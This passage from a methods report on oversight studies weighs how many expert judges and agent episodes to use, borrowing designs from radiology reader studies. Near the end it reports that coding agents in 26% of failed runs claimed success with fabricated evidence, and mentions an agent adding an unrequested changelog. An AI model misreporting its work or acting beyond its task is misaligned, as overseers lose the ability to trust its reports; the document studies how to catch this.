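Suppose each of $n$ episodes gets $m$ judges, and every episode gets its own judges. The variance of the average score is

$$\operatorname{Var} = \frac{\sigma_e^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_j^2}{nm}.$$

Here $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation of the episodes' long-run scores, where an episode's long-run score is the average it would get from a very large number of judges. If 80% of judges would be right about an easy episode and 20% about a hard one, their long-run scores are 0.8 and 0.2. $\sigma_j$ measures how far single judgments of the same episode scatter around its long-run score. Extra judges reduce only the variance from $\sigma_j$, while extra episodes also reduce the variance from $\sigma_e$.

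The study costs

$$n(c_e + m\,c_j),$$

where $c_j$ is the price of one judgment and $c_e$ is everything an episode costs before anyone under test judges it, mainly the agent run and the reference verdict. With a budget $B$, the number of episodes is $B/(c_e + m\,c_j)$. Putting this into the variance gives

$$\operatorname{Var} = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sigma_e^2 c_e + \sigma_j^2 c_j + m\,\sigma_e^2 c_j + \frac{\sigma_j^2 c_e}{m}\right).$$

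Only the last two terms depend on $m$. One grows with $m$ and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal:

$$m = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sigma_e^2}\cdot\frac{c_e}{c_j}}.$$

The best number of judges per episode doesn't depend on the budget, so a study with more money should buy more episodes and keep the same number of judges on each. Since $m$ has to be a whole number, going from $m$ to $m+1$ judges lowers the variance for a given budget only if the expression under the square root is larger than $m(m+1)$. It must be above 2 to justify a second judge and above 6 to justify a third.

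This example assumes that $\sigma_e$ and $\sigma_j$ are equal and that each judgment of a long episode costs $260, as in the earlier budget. If an episode costs $50 apart from judging, the formula gives 0.44 judges per episode, so one is best. If it costs $1,000 because experts have to establish the reference verdict, the formula gives 1.96, so two are best. The table shows what $50,000 buys when accuracy is near 50%.

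| Judges per episode | Episodes at $50 each | Standard error | Episodes at $1,000 each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 161 | 3.9 points | 39 | 8.0 points |
| 2 | 87 | 4.6 points | 32 | 7.7 points |
| 3 | 60 | 5.3 points | 28 | 7.7 points |

Choosing wrongly between more episodes and more judges per episode matters a lot when episodes are cheap but hardly at all when they are expensive. With expensive episodes, a second judge lowers the standard error by only 0.3 points.

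Researchers can estimate the two variances from a pilot in which two judges grade each episode. If exactly one of the two is right on a share $D$ of the episodes, then $\sigma_j^2$ is $D/2$, and $\sigma_e^2$ is the rest of the total variance, $a(1-a) - D/2$, where $a$ is the average accuracy. With 70% accuracy and 30% disagreement, the variances are 0.15 and 0.06, a ratio of 2.5, so an episode that costs $1,000 should get three judges. But if the judges disagree on six episodes in a pilot of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 52%, so the ratio will be a rough guess. The closest thing to a measurement for long professional work is the 71% agreement between graders in GDPval. If we ignore ties and assume a win rate near one half, this implies a ratio of about 1.4, though those graders were comparing deliverables, and nobody scored their judgments against a reference verdict.

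### What the variances mean in a paired comparison

When experts judge each episode under both conditions, its score is the difference between the two verdicts. $\sigma_e$ then measures how much the assistant's benefit varies between episodes and no longer includes differences in their difficulty. The noise $\sigma_j$ includes the chance errors of both verdicts, and $c_j$ is the price of a pair of judgments, $520.

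Suppose half of the episodes are easy and half are hard. Unaided judges are right on 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, and the assistant raises only the second figure, to 60%. The average gain is then 20 points. The variance of the gain between episodes is 0.04, while the chance errors of the two verdicts contribute 0.36. If episodes cost $1,000 each, the formula now recommends four pairs of judgments per episode. A $50,000 budget then covers 16 episodes and gives a standard error of 9.0 points, compared with 24 episodes and 9.6 points for two pairs, or 32 episodes and 11.2 points for one. Most of the improvement comes from the second pair, and none of these studies has 80% power to detect the 20-point gain.

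If an assistant helped equally on every episode, $\sigma_e$ would be zero and the formula would give an unlimited number of judges on a single episode. But researchers can only learn that the benefit is constant by testing many episodes, and even 16 are few for finding out whether an assistant fails on some kind of task. Researchers who want to draw conclusions about agent work in general should therefore set a minimum number of episodes first and apply the formula only above that minimum.

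### Why rating studies recommend different things

Researchers who collect human ratings of text have tested this trade-off repeatedly, and their recommendations conflict.

Two studies favor more items over more judges per item. Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, had 60 people rate summaries of 100 news articles, with three people on each summary. They fitted a statistical model to the ratings and used it to simulate other designs with the same total number of judgments. Designs that gave each rater their own articles always had more power than designs in which raters shared articles, especially when the total number of judgments was small.

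*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) reached the same conclusion with professional translators, who marked errors in machine translations of 181 documents. Three translators rated each translation, so the researchers could draw many smaller studies from the data and check how often two such studies agreed about which systems were better. Studies with one rating on each of $n$ documents were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings on each of $n/2$ documents.

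The formula explains both results. These comparisons hold the total number of ratings fixed, which amounts to treating an extra document as free. With $N$ ratings in total, the variance is

$$\frac{m\,\sigma_e^2 + \sigma_j^2}{N},$$

which grows with $m$ whatever the two variances are. If they are equal, putting three judges on each item doubles the variance. Riley and colleagues write that the answer depends on whether raters or items add more noise. For a plain average over free items, though, that affects only how much is lost by adding raters, and one rater per item is never worse.

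Homan and colleagues found that whether to add items or responses per item depends on the metric. They simulated two AI models, one that matched the human raters and one that was slightly off, and tested different ways to spread a fixed number of human responses across items. When they scored the models by average absolute error, more responses per item worked better, in some cases up to about 100. When they counted the items on which each model came closer to the human average, more items worked better.

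Suppose responses to the same item have a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale, and one model is unbiased while a worse one averages 5 points too high on every item. With one human rating and one response from each model per item, the average absolute error is 22.6 points for the better model and 22.9 for the worse one, because random variation hides most of the difference. With 25 human ratings and 25 responses from each model per item, the errors are 4.5 and 6.2. The gap grows from 0.4 points to 1.7, and its standard error is about the same with 100 items at 25 responses each as with 2,500 items at one. Adding items can't remove the error caused by random variation, because an absolute error is positive whether chance pushes the score up or down.

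In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) ran a similar simulation for ratings that fall into categories, such as safe or unsafe. The smallest budget that separated the two models almost always used more than ten ratings per item. For every dataset, at least one metric could separate the models with 1,000 total ratings or fewer. Metrics that compare the full spread of opinions gained most from extra ratings.

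### When the same judges rate everything

Card and colleagues recommend more raters per item, but their simulations don't hold the budget fixed, so a study with ten raters per item costs more than one with three. The simulations also assume that every rater rates every item, so the number of raters per item is also the number of raters in the whole study. Their recommendation therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with the two studies that favor more items.

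The variance formula has a gap here. It assumes new judges for every episode, but in most studies the same few people judge many episodes. If some of them favor one system, or one way of judging, their preference appears in every episode they judge, and more episodes don't average it out. For a comparison of two systems, in which $W$ raters give $N$ pairs of ratings on $n$ items, the variance is

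$$\frac{\sigma_i^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{W} + \frac{2\sigma^2}{N},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is how much the difference between the systems varies across items, $\sigma_w$ is how much it varies across raters, and $\sigma$ is the remaining noise in a single rating. Card and colleagues estimated these at 0.14, 0.11 and 0.26, on a scale from 0 to 1, for datasets with high variance. The table applies the formula to five designs.

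| Design | Items | Raters | Pairs of ratings | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three raters share the same items | 100 | 3 | 300 | 0.19 |
| Three raters, different items for each | 300 | 3 | 300 | 0.19 |
| Ten raters share the same items | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.11 |
| Thirty raters with ten items each, three raters per item | 100 | 30 | 300 | 0.09 |
| Thirty raters with ten items each, one rater per item | 300 | 30 | 300 | 0.08 |

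The 0.19 in the first row is close to the 0.2 that Card and colleagues got from simulation. With only three raters, tripling the number of items barely helps, because 86% of the variance in the first design comes from differences between raters. Using thirty raters instead of three for the same number of ratings halves the minimum detectable effect. With thirty raters, spreading them over more items helps a little more. The advice to add raters and the advice to add items are therefore compatible, because a study needs enough different raters but rarely needs them to rate the same items.

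Steen and Markert found in their own data that power dropped sharply when only a few people did all the rating. They also found that when three people rated everything and the analysis treated their ratings as independent, a standard test showed a significant difference between equally good systems in about 40% of simulated studies, rather than the nominal 5%.

In the newest study in this line, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) also model the raters. They criticize earlier simulations, including those by Homan and colleagues, for treating the ratings of different items as independent. They resampled real ratings from datasets that record who gave each one. One, DICES, has 350 conversations that 123 people each rated for safety. Another has comments that raters judged for toxicity in batches of 20. When the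 resampling kept track of raters across items, the best number of responses per item for absolute error rose from 40 to 100 on DICES and from 9 to 20 on the toxicity data. The smallest sufficient budget for the toxicity data rose from 500 responses to 1,000.

For plain accuracy on the toxicity data, however, one response per item remained best, although the necessary budget rose from 500 to 2,500. In DICES, as in the simulations by Card and colleagues, every rater rates every item, so adding responses per item also enlarges the rater pool. The higher number of responses per item may therefore partly reflect a need for more raters overall. The study supports larger rater pools more clearly than it supports assigning many raters to the same item.

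### What carries over to judges who spend hours on each case

The raters in all these studies judged short texts, such as comments, conversations, summaries and translations. For long agent episodes, the assumption that items are free holds only when the right verdicts are already known, for example because the researchers planted the defects. One judge per episode is then the right choice. When three experts have to establish each reference verdict, as in the earlier budget, an episode costs about $800 before anyone being tested sees it. That is more than twice the price of a judgment, so a second judge is worth paying for if the variances are equal.

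Putting 100 experts on one episode is impractical because the judgments alone would cost $26,000. An oversight study also has little reason to do it. The toxicity and safety datasets need many raters to measure the spread of opinion, because the raters' opinions define the truth. An oversight study normally scores each verdict as right or wrong and averages the scores, which avoids the problem with absolute errors.

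Errors in the reference verdict still matter because they shrink the measured gap, and adding episodes doesn't correct this. In the earlier example, a reference that was wrong 10% of the time turned a gap of 15 points into 12. If a single expert is that unreliable, a majority of three experts with independent errors is wrong 2.8% of the time and would measure the gap as 14.2 points. A single expert is still cheaper if the study only needs to detect the gap. The study then needs 39% more episodes than with three experts, but each episode costs $780 with its two judgments, compared with $1,300. To estimate the size of the gap, researchers should pay for the panel or correct for a measured error rate.

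Differences between judges probably carry over too. The translators in the study by Riley and colleagues did this work regularly, but one could rate an error minor that another rated major. On a single English-Chinese document, two translators' rankings of the systems correlated at 0.29 on average. Over all the documents they shared, the correlation was 0.85. Experts can disagree a lot about single cases and still agree about averages, which favors collecting many cases.

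Following the advice to use many raters with a few items each gets expensive when each judge needs training. The training time in the earlier budget costs $480 per judge. Spread over two episodes, that nearly doubles the cost of a judgment, from $260 to $500, while over ten it adds $48. Ten judges with six episodes each may be a reasonable compromise for a study with 60 judgments, though nobody seems to have measured how much expert judges of long agent work differ from one another. All of the formulas also assume that judges make independent errors. If an agent's report contains a mistake that most specialists would overlook, hiring a second specialist adds very little information.

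### Asking a second judge only when needed

If every episode gets the same number of judges, obvious episodes cost as much to grade as doubtful ones. An adaptive rule adds a second judge only if the first was unsure or disagreed with an automatic grade, which is a cheap verdict from tests or an AI model.

Adaptive rules can save many expert judgments when experts are producing reference verdicts. Suppose an expert is right 90% of the time and an automatic grader 80%, with independent errors. They disagree on 26% of episodes, and a second expert decides those. The final verdicts are wrong 4.6% of the time and take an average of 1.26 expert judgments per episode. One expert alone would be wrong 10% of the time. A majority vote of three experts would be wrong 2.8% of the time but would take more than twice as many judgments as the adaptive rule.

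The saving depends on the expert and the automatic grader making independent errors. Suppose the same plausible mistakes lead both to the wrong verdict, so that the grader is wrong on 80% of the episodes the expert gets wrong. The two then agree on most of the expert's wrong verdicts, so those episodes never go to a second expert, and the final error rate is 9.4%. The remaining errors also tend to match the automatic grader's. If a study uses these verdicts to test an AI assistant that gives the same answers as the grader, a judge who always follows the assistant is right 80% of the time but scores 89% against the verdicts. An unaided judge who is right 75% of the time, with independent errors, scores 70%, so a true gap of 5 points is measured as 19.

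Researchers can guard against this by also sending a second expert a random sample of the episodes on which the first expert and the automatic grader agreed, without showing either grade. They can also avoid using a grader that resembles the assistant under test.

Rechecking only one kind of verdict biases the measured success rate. If half of the episodes succeeded and each expert judges 90% of episodes correctly, rechecking only the rejections and letting the second expert decide gives a measured success rate of 59%. The rate is too high because the second expert wrongly accepts some failures, while the first expert's wrong acceptances are never corrected.

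Adding judges selectively can distort a measurement of the judges' own accuracy even more easily. Suppose judges are right on 70% of episodes, and researchers add a second judge whenever the first disagrees with the same independent automatic grader. The grader is more likely to disagree with a wrong verdict than a right one, so most second judges are assigned to episodes the first judge got wrong. If the researchers average the two verdicts wherever there is a second judge, the measured accuracy is 76%, though every judge is right 70% of the time.

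Adding a second judge only when the first is unsure can favor one condition. Suppose an assistant makes judges more confident but no more accurate. First verdicts are right 78% of the time with or without it, but unaided judges are unsure about 30% of episodes and aided judges about 10%. If a second judge replaces the unsure verdicts and raises accuracy on them from 50% to 60%, overall accuracy rises to 81% without the assistant and 79% with it. The assistant then appears harmful because fewer of the aided judges' verdicts were replaced.

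The simplest protection is to compare the conditions on first verdicts only. If researchers also want to count second verdicts, they can choose which episodes get a second judge at random, with probabilities fixed in advance, and average the verdicts within each episode before averaging across episodes. The random second verdicts can also be used to estimate $\sigma_j$, which the allocation formula needs for the next study. Giving up adaptivity loses little precision. Suppose judges are right 90% of the time on half the episodes and 50% of the time on the other half, and the budget allows a second judge for half of all episodes. Sending the second judges to the harder half reduces the judges' part of the variance by only 16% compared with choosing at random.

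## What can be borrowed from radiology's reader studies?

When a few experts judge many episodes, both the judges and the episodes are samples from larger groups. Radiology researchers face the same problem when they test a new scanner or software aid. They have a few radiologists read a set of scans with and without the new technology and compare their accuracy, and the result has to hold for other radiologists and patients. Statisticians call this a multi-reader multi-case study. Its readers correspond to judges and its cases to episodes.

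These studies are small, usually with 4 to 10 radiologists, 25 to 100 patients who have the disease and 25 to 100 who don't, according to *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis*. Researchers also use them to test AI aids, so they are the closest match to experiments on oversight tools. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, for example, an aid modestly improved how well readers' scores separated malignant from benign lesions and shortened reading times, but didn't significantly change the accuracy of their decisions.

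### The Obuchowski–Rockette model

The most common analysis uses a model that Obuchowski and Rockette proposed in 1995. Smith and Hillis (2025), in *MRMCaov for R User Guide*, apply it to a study in which five radiologists looked for a tear in the aorta on two kinds of MRI scan. Of the 114 patients, 45 had a tear. Readers found 82% of the tears with the first kind of scan and 92% with the second. (In agent grading, the same measure would be the share of failed episodes that a judge rejects.)

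The analysis reduces each reader's work to one score per condition, so this study gives ten numbers. The model for reader $j$'s score under condition $i$ is

$$\hat\theta_{ij} = \mu + \tau_i + R_j + (\tau R)_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, and $\tau_i$ is the effect of the condition, which is what the researchers want to know. $R_j$ is how much better or worse than average the reader is in general, and it cancels in the comparison because every reader uses both conditions. The reader-by-condition term $(\tau R)_{ij}$ allows some readers to benefit more than others. In the example, the second kind of scan helped one reader by 4 points and another by 20. Some of that spread is chance, which belongs to the error $\varepsilon_{ij}$, because a reader's score would have been different with another 45 patients or with the same scans on another day.

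An ordinary analysis of variance would treat the ten errors as independent, but all five readers saw the same patients, so if those patients had unusually visible tears, every score is too high. The model therefore includes three covariances. $\text{Cov}_1$ links the errors of one reader under the two conditions, $\text{Cov}_2$ links two readers under the same condition, and $\text{Cov}_3$ links two readers under different conditions. With $r$ readers, the variance of the difference between the two average scores is

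$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat d) = \frac{2}{r}\left[\sigma^2_{TR} + \sigma^2_\varepsilon - \text{Cov}_1 + (r-1)(\text{Cov}_2 - \text{Cov}_3)\right],$$

where $\sigma^2_{TR}$ is the variance of the reader-by-condition term and $\sigma^2_\varepsilon$ that of the error.

Adding readers shrinks every part of the variance except the last, $\text{Cov}_2 - \text{Cov}_3$, which is positive when some patients are easier for all readers under one condition than under the other. In the example, the standard error is 3.8 points with five readers, and an unlimited number of readers would reduce it only to 2.7, because they would all be reading the same 45 patients.

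The test compares the observed difference with this noise:

$$F = \frac{MS(T)}{MS(TR) + r\,\max(\widehat{\text{Cov}}_2 - \widehat{\text{Cov}}_3,\ 0)}.$$

With two conditions, $MS(T)$ is $r/2$ times the squared difference between the averages, and $MS(TR)$ is half the variance of the five readers' individual differences. The 10-point gain gives an $F$ of 6.69 and a p-value of 0.02.

To get the p-value, researchers also need the degrees of freedom, which express how reliably the study has estimated its own noise. $MS(TR)$ comes from only $r$ differences and has $r-1$ degrees of freedom, or four in the example. The covariances come from the patients, and the method treats them as known precisely. The formula that Hillis derived combines the two:

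$$df = (r-1)\left(\frac{MS(TR) + r\,\max(\widehat{\text{Cov}}_2 - \widehat{\text{Cov}}_3,\ 0)}{MS(TR)}\right)^2.$$

In the example, the ratio in parentheses is 1.98 and there are 15.7 degrees of freedom. A difference must be at least 2.12 standard errors from zero to be significant, compared with 1.96 in a very large study. The threshold would be 2.78 with four degrees of freedom and 4.30 with two, the number that three readers provide.

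### Treating judges as fixed

A researcher who drops the reader-by-condition variance from the formula treats the readers as fixed, so the result holds for new patients but only when these readers see them. To generalize to other readers, the researcher has to treat the study's readers as random, meaning as a sample from a larger group.

Whether readers are treated as random or fixed can decide whether a result is significant. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, analyze the same aorta data using the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The two kinds of scan had AUCs of 0.897 and 0.941. With random readers, the p-value for the difference is 0.052. Putting the paper's variance estimates into the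 formula for fixed readers gives about 0.02.

To detect an AUC difference of 0.05 with 80% power, five readers need 213 patients if they are treated as a random sample and 126 if they are treated as fixed. In the program's calculations, three random readers didn't reach 80% power even with 2,000 patients, because adding patients doesn't help estimate how much readers differ. Eight random readers need only 134 patients. The number of readings barely changes (2,130 with five readers and 2,144 with eight), so adding readers mainly reduces the number of patients needed or, in agent work, the number of episodes that need reference verdicts.

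The same formulas work for judges of agent episodes. Suppose four experts each judge every episode with and without an assistant. As in the earlier example of easy and hard episodes, the assistant's benefit has a variance of 0.04 between episodes, and chance errors in the two verdicts add 0.36. Suppose the benefit also varies between experts with a standard deviation of 10 points, close to the 11 points that Card and colleagues estimated for raters of text. The table shows the effect of treating the four experts as fixed when the researchers want to draw a conclusion about experts in general.

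| Episodes | Correct standard error | Standard error with fixed judges | Correct 95% margin | Margin with fixed judges | False positive rate with fixed judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.5 points | 8.1 points | ±24 points | ±16 points | 10% |
| 50 | 7.1 points | 5.1 points | ±19 points | ±10 points | 16% |
| 100 | 6.2 points | 3.6 points | ±18 points | ±7 points | 25% |

The false positive rate should be 5%, but it rises as the study adds episodes. The fixed analysis estimates the effect for these four people more and more precisely, and the researchers mistake that for precision about everyone else. With 100 episodes, a quarter of studies would find an effect even if the assistant had none on average.

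Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, preferably more, for any claim about readers in general. For studies with fewer, they recommend the fixed analysis with a clear statement of what it covers. The fixed analysis is a reasonable choice for a company that wants to know whether a tool helps its own three reviewers.

### Two other ways to do the analysis

For each reader and condition, the Dorfman–Berbaum–Metz method, from 1992, calculates the score with all $c$ cases and again with each case $k$ left out. It uses the two scores to form a "pseudovalue" for that case, $c\,\hat\theta - (c-1)\,\hat\theta_{(k)}$, and runs an analysis of variance on the pseudovalues with readers and cases as random effects. When the score is plain accuracy, the pseudovalue is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. If every reader reads every case under every condition, the method is equivalent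 to Obuchowski and Rockette's with covariances estimated in the same leave-one-out way. Hillis and Schartz prefer Obuchowski and Rockette's method because its statistical foundation is firmer and it extends to other designs.

Gallas and colleagues' U-statistic method doesn't assume a model of the readers' scores. The AUC is an average over all pairs of one diseased and one healthy case, so its variance can be written exactly as a sum of seven components, for readers, cases and their combinations. The method can handle missing scores, which helps when judges drop out, and it simplifies planning a study with a different share of diseased cases. It only works for metrics that are averages of this sort, which include accuracy.

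Researchers don't need to worry much about which analysis method they choose. In *Multi-reader ROC studies with split-plot designs*, Obuchowski, Gallas and Hillis compared three methods, including modified versions of the Obuchowski-Rockette and U-statistic methods. All three had false positive rates close to the intended level and nearly identical power.

### Splitting the readers and cases into blocks

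In a fully crossed design, every reader reads every case under every condition. This gives the most statistical power for a fixed set of readers and cases, but it requires the most readings. A split-plot design is only partly crossed.

One kind of split-plot design gives each condition its own readers. Researchers use it when they have no choice, for example when radiologists are trained in only one technique. In *Clinical Performance of Contrast-Enhanced Mammography Versus Breast MRI*, the same four radiologists read mammograms with and without the contrast images, and a separate group of four read the MRI scans. A study with separate readers needs more readers and more readings, because differences in skill no longer cancel. Using the variances from the aorta study, Hillis and Schartz calculated that such a study would need 20 readers and 2,700 readings to match the power of a fully crossed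 study with eight readers and 2,144 readings.

A paired split-plot design divides both readers and cases into blocks, and each block of readers reads only its own cases, but under both conditions. The mammography trial that led Obuchowski and colleagues to compare methods had 36 readers and 200 patients, and each reader read 50 patients' cases. That is a quarter of the reading in a fully crossed design, and each patient still had nine readers on average.

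Chen, Gong and Gallas (2018), in *Paired split-plot designs of multireader multicase studies*, showed analytically that for the same number of readers and readings, the paired split-plot design is more precise than the fully crossed one. Equivalently, it reaches the same power with fewer readings. The price is that it needs more cases with a known diagnosis. Gallas (2022), in *Tutorial on Reader Study Designs and MRMC Analysis*, summarizes the result as

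$$\operatorname{Var} = \frac{V_R}{N_R} + \frac{V_C}{N_G},$$

where $N_R$ is the number of readers and $N_G$ the number of blocks. $V_R$ is the variance that comes from readers, and $V_C$ is the variance that comes from the cases in one block. If each reader's workload stays the same, adding blocks brings in new cases and shrinks the second part. In a fully crossed study, by contrast, the tenth reader of a scan mostly repeats what the first nine have already shown. If the new technique helped equally on every case, $V_C$ would be zero and splitting would gain nothing.

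Gallas, Chen and colleagues, in *Impact of Prevalence and Case Distribution in Lab-based Diagnostic Imaging Studies*, used this split-plot design to compare digital with film mammograms in five studies, each with 20 radiologists in four blocks. For one of them, which included 308 women without cancer, Gallas also gives the precision that a fully crossed study would have had. In the split-plot study, each radiologist read 154 of these women's mammograms per condition, and the standard error for specificity, the share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared, was 0.040. If each radiologist had read all 308 per condition, the standard error would have been 0.039, so doubling the reading would have barely improved precision.

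Gallas's comparison of AUCs appears to favor the split-plot study even more, but it is less reliable. He gives standard errors of 0.023 for 3,480 readings in the split-plot study and 0.041 for 8,700 in the fully crossed one. However, the split-plot study has 80 cancers and the fully crossed study only 30, so some of the gain in precision comes from having more cancers rather than from the blocks. The fully crossed total also includes 2,540 readings of cancers per condition, although 20 readers and 30 cancers make only 600. With 600, the total would be 6,760, still about twice as many readings as in the split-plot study.

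### Twelve experts and forty episodes

Suppose 12 experts are available to test an assistant on 40 long episodes. The researchers form four blocks, each with three experts and ten episodes. Each expert judges the ten episodes in their block under both conditions, which makes 20 judgments per expert and 240 in total. At 2.16 hours per judgment, as in the earlier budget, that is 518 hours, or 43 per expert.

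If every expert judged all 40 episodes twice, the study would take 2,074 hours, or 173 per expert, which is more than a month of full-time work. The table compares the two designs with two others, using the variances assumed for the four judges above. The reference verdicts come from three additional experts per episode.

| Design with 12 experts | Episodes | Judgments per expert | Hours of judging | Hours for reference verdicts | Standard error |
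|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully crossed, 40 episodes | 40 | 80 | 2,074 | 259 | 5.1 points |
| Four blocks of three experts | 40 | 20 | 518 | 259 | 7.0 points |
| Fully crossed, 10 episodes | 10 | 20 | 518 | 65 | 8.9 points |
| Separate episodes for each expert | 120 | 20 | 518 | 778 | 6.5 points |

The four blocks take a quarter of the judging time of the large fully crossed study, but the standard error rises from 5.1 to 7.0 points. They take the same judging time as the small fully crossed study and are more precise, as Chen and colleagues' result predicts.

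The small fully crossed study needs fewer reference verdicts. Using the time saved to add episodes would bring it to 13, with a standard error of about 7.8 points, still worse than the blocks. Fully crossing would only catch up if each reference verdict took about 17 expert hours, the time eight experts would need to review the episode. Giving each expert separate episodes is slightly more precise, but the reference verdicts then take longer than the judging. With these judging and reference times, the allocation formula gives four judges per episode as the best number, so blocks of three are close to the best choice.

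The four-block study has a minimum detectable effect of about 20 points, or slightly more with the larger critical value needed with so few judges. It would cost about $93,000 at $120 an hour, not counting training and agent runs. So even a design that uses expert hours well, with almost twice the budget of the earlier example, can detect only a large effect.

It also falls short of the second of Gallas's two rules of thumb. He recommends at least three readers per case, to estimate how much readers vary, and at least 20 cases of each kind per reader, to estimate each reader's performance. Each expert here sees about five successes and five failures. Meeting the second rule would take 40 episodes per expert, which would again require 173 hours. Researchers who only want the average effect don't need good estimates for individual experts, but without them they won't be able to tell which experts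 the assistant helps.

When each expert grades separate episodes, the analysis can be simple. The researchers calculate one difference per expert and run a paired t-test on the 12 differences, with 11 degrees of freedom. This accounts for the variation between experts. With three experts per episode, the differences within a block are correlated, so the researchers need one of the methods above.

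### Recording a verdict and then a score

Gallas and colleagues collected answers in two steps, a practice also worth borrowing. Radiologists first made the decision they make in their normal work, whether to call the woman back for more tests, and then gave a score on a 101-point scale within the chosen answer. The scores rank the cases finely enough to calculate an AUC, and they are always consistent with the decision. A judge of agent episodes could likewise accept or reject the work and then score it, which would give researchers a graded measure as well as accuracy.

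The radiologists' call-back decisions changed more with the mix of cases than their ratings did. In three of the five studies, the share of women with cancer was 11%, 27% and 46%, and the researchers told the radiologists roughly what to expect. As the share rose, the radiologists called back more women. With digital mammograms, they found 68%, 72% and 75% of the cancers, but correctly cleared 61%, 59% and 53% of the healthy women. The AUC, which is calculated from the ratings, stayed between 0.70 and 0.72.

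Oversight studies often use half successes and half failures, although a good agent may succeed much more than half the time. If judges of agent work react like radiologists, they will reject more in the study than they would in practice, so the measured rates of wrong acceptances and wrong rejections won't match those in practice. The AUC will probably change less, but it doesn't show how many bad results a reviewer would accept, because that also depends on how strict the reviewer is.

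### Where the comparison with radiology breaks down

A radiologist can read a screening mammogram in about a minute. Gallas and colleagues collected 20,382 readings, which would take about 340 hours at that speed. At 2.16 hours each, they would take 44,000 hours, or about 22 years of full-time work. Radiology's statistical methods developed alongside studies with many short readings. Hillis and Schartz treat the covariances as nearly known because a study typically has at least 50 cases. With ten episodes per block, the covariance estimates are rough, so the p-values are less trustworthy than in radiology.

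Radiology also has much better reference verdicts. In the mammography studies, a laboratory had confirmed each cancer from tissue, and a woman counted as healthy if no cancer was found during up to 455 days of follow-up. *Clinical Performance of Contrast-Enhanced Mammography Versus Breast MRI* required at least 24 months of follow-up for lesions that had not been biopsied. Tissue results and follow-up don't depend on another radiologist's opinion of the same image, whereas the reference for most long agent episodes is only the opinion of more experts.

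Gallas and colleagues could also take their cases from an earlier trial of more than 40,000 women, which had already established who had cancer, so the extra cases in a split-plot design cost little. Agent researchers have this advantage only when they reuse episodes with trusted verdicts or plant the defects themselves.

Carry-over is also a bigger threat in the 12-expert study than in radiology. According to *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*, radiology studies often leave at least a month between two readings of the same case.

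Radiologists in a reader study all do the same job on similar images. Those in the mammography studies were certified, and half had read at least 8,000 digital mammograms in the previous two years. Agent episodes can range from legal memos to database repairs, and no expert can judge them all. Blocks suit such varied episodes because lawyers can judge one set and engineers another. But the assistant's benefit may differ between fields, and four blocks sample only four fields. If the benefit has a standard deviation of 10 points across fields, the four-block study's standard error for a claim about expert work in general rises from 7.0 to 8.6 points.

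Even in radiology, a careful reader study can disagree with what happens in practice. In the large trial that supplied the images, digital mammograms had an AUC of 0.78 for women with dense breasts, compared with 0.68 for film. Gallas and colleagues sized their studies to detect a difference about that large, and their standard errors were as small as planned. They found no advantage for digital images in any of the five studies, and film did slightly better. Their radiologists saw no earlier images of the same woman, and the original software for processing the digital images was no longer available. An expert judging an agent's work for a study also lacks context that the person who requested the work would have, such as the report's purpose or which numbers looked wrong last quarter.

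## Should experts grade the final artifact, sampled segments or the whole trajectory?

An expert who lacks the requester's context can find some of it in the trajectory, which records the agent's searches, assumptions and failed attempts. But reading a trajectory takes time. For the eight-hour task in the earlier budget, grading the final artifact costs about $259, while tracing the whole trajectory at a judging ratio of 1 costs $960.

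Grading a sample of segments looks like a compromise between grading the final artifact and grading the whole trajectory. Suppose the expert needs 49 minutes to learn the task and 431 minutes to read everything the agent did. Learning the task and reading a fifth of the segments would take 135 minutes and cost $270, slightly more than grading the artifact. If the expert also has to read the segment before each sampled one for context, the cost rises to about $440.

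### The final artifact

A judge of the artifact reads the request and the finished files, and can run the code or look up the result in a database. For some failures this is much quicker than reading the trajectory. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1,794 runs of command-line coding agents. One agent had to build a website inside a code repository. Its command to move into the repository failed without printing anything, so the agent built the whole site in the wrong folder. The first error message came at step 23. A judge who opens the repository at the end sees at once that the site isn't there, while a judge who reads from the start could easily miss a command with no output.

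The final artifact doesn't show how the agent produced it. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which several agents together correctly answered a question with the name of an actor. The agent that had to check whether the man was an actor reasoned that he was a software engineer, then answered "yes". A judge who grades only the answer would not learn that the check had failed and that the agents were lucky. A judge who opens only the requested result would also miss forbidden steps, such as the unrequested changelog in the AgentHorizon recording.

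The agent's own account is also not a safe substitute for the trajectory. In 26% of the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues analyzed, the agent claimed success with fabricated evidence. A judge of the artifact should therefore run the tests independently and not rely on the agent's test report.

Judges also miss faults in plain view. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants were given short Python functions, 71 of which contained a silent defect, and fixed 28 of them. In 65 of the 71 cases they did more than run the checks supplied with the task, so skipping the review doesn't explain the misses. But many of the extra checks could not have exposed the defect. In one task, the code ignored refunds that it should have subtracted from a customer's bill. Rerunning the supplied example didn't reveal this, and neither did a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge and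 an equal refund did, because the balance should have been zero.

Participants produced evidence of the defect in only 35 cases, and in five of those they didn't recognize what it meant. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases in which the defect remained. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognized the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

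Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though these groups had only six and seven people. The share fixed also ranged from 8% to 75% between tasks, so the overall 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted.

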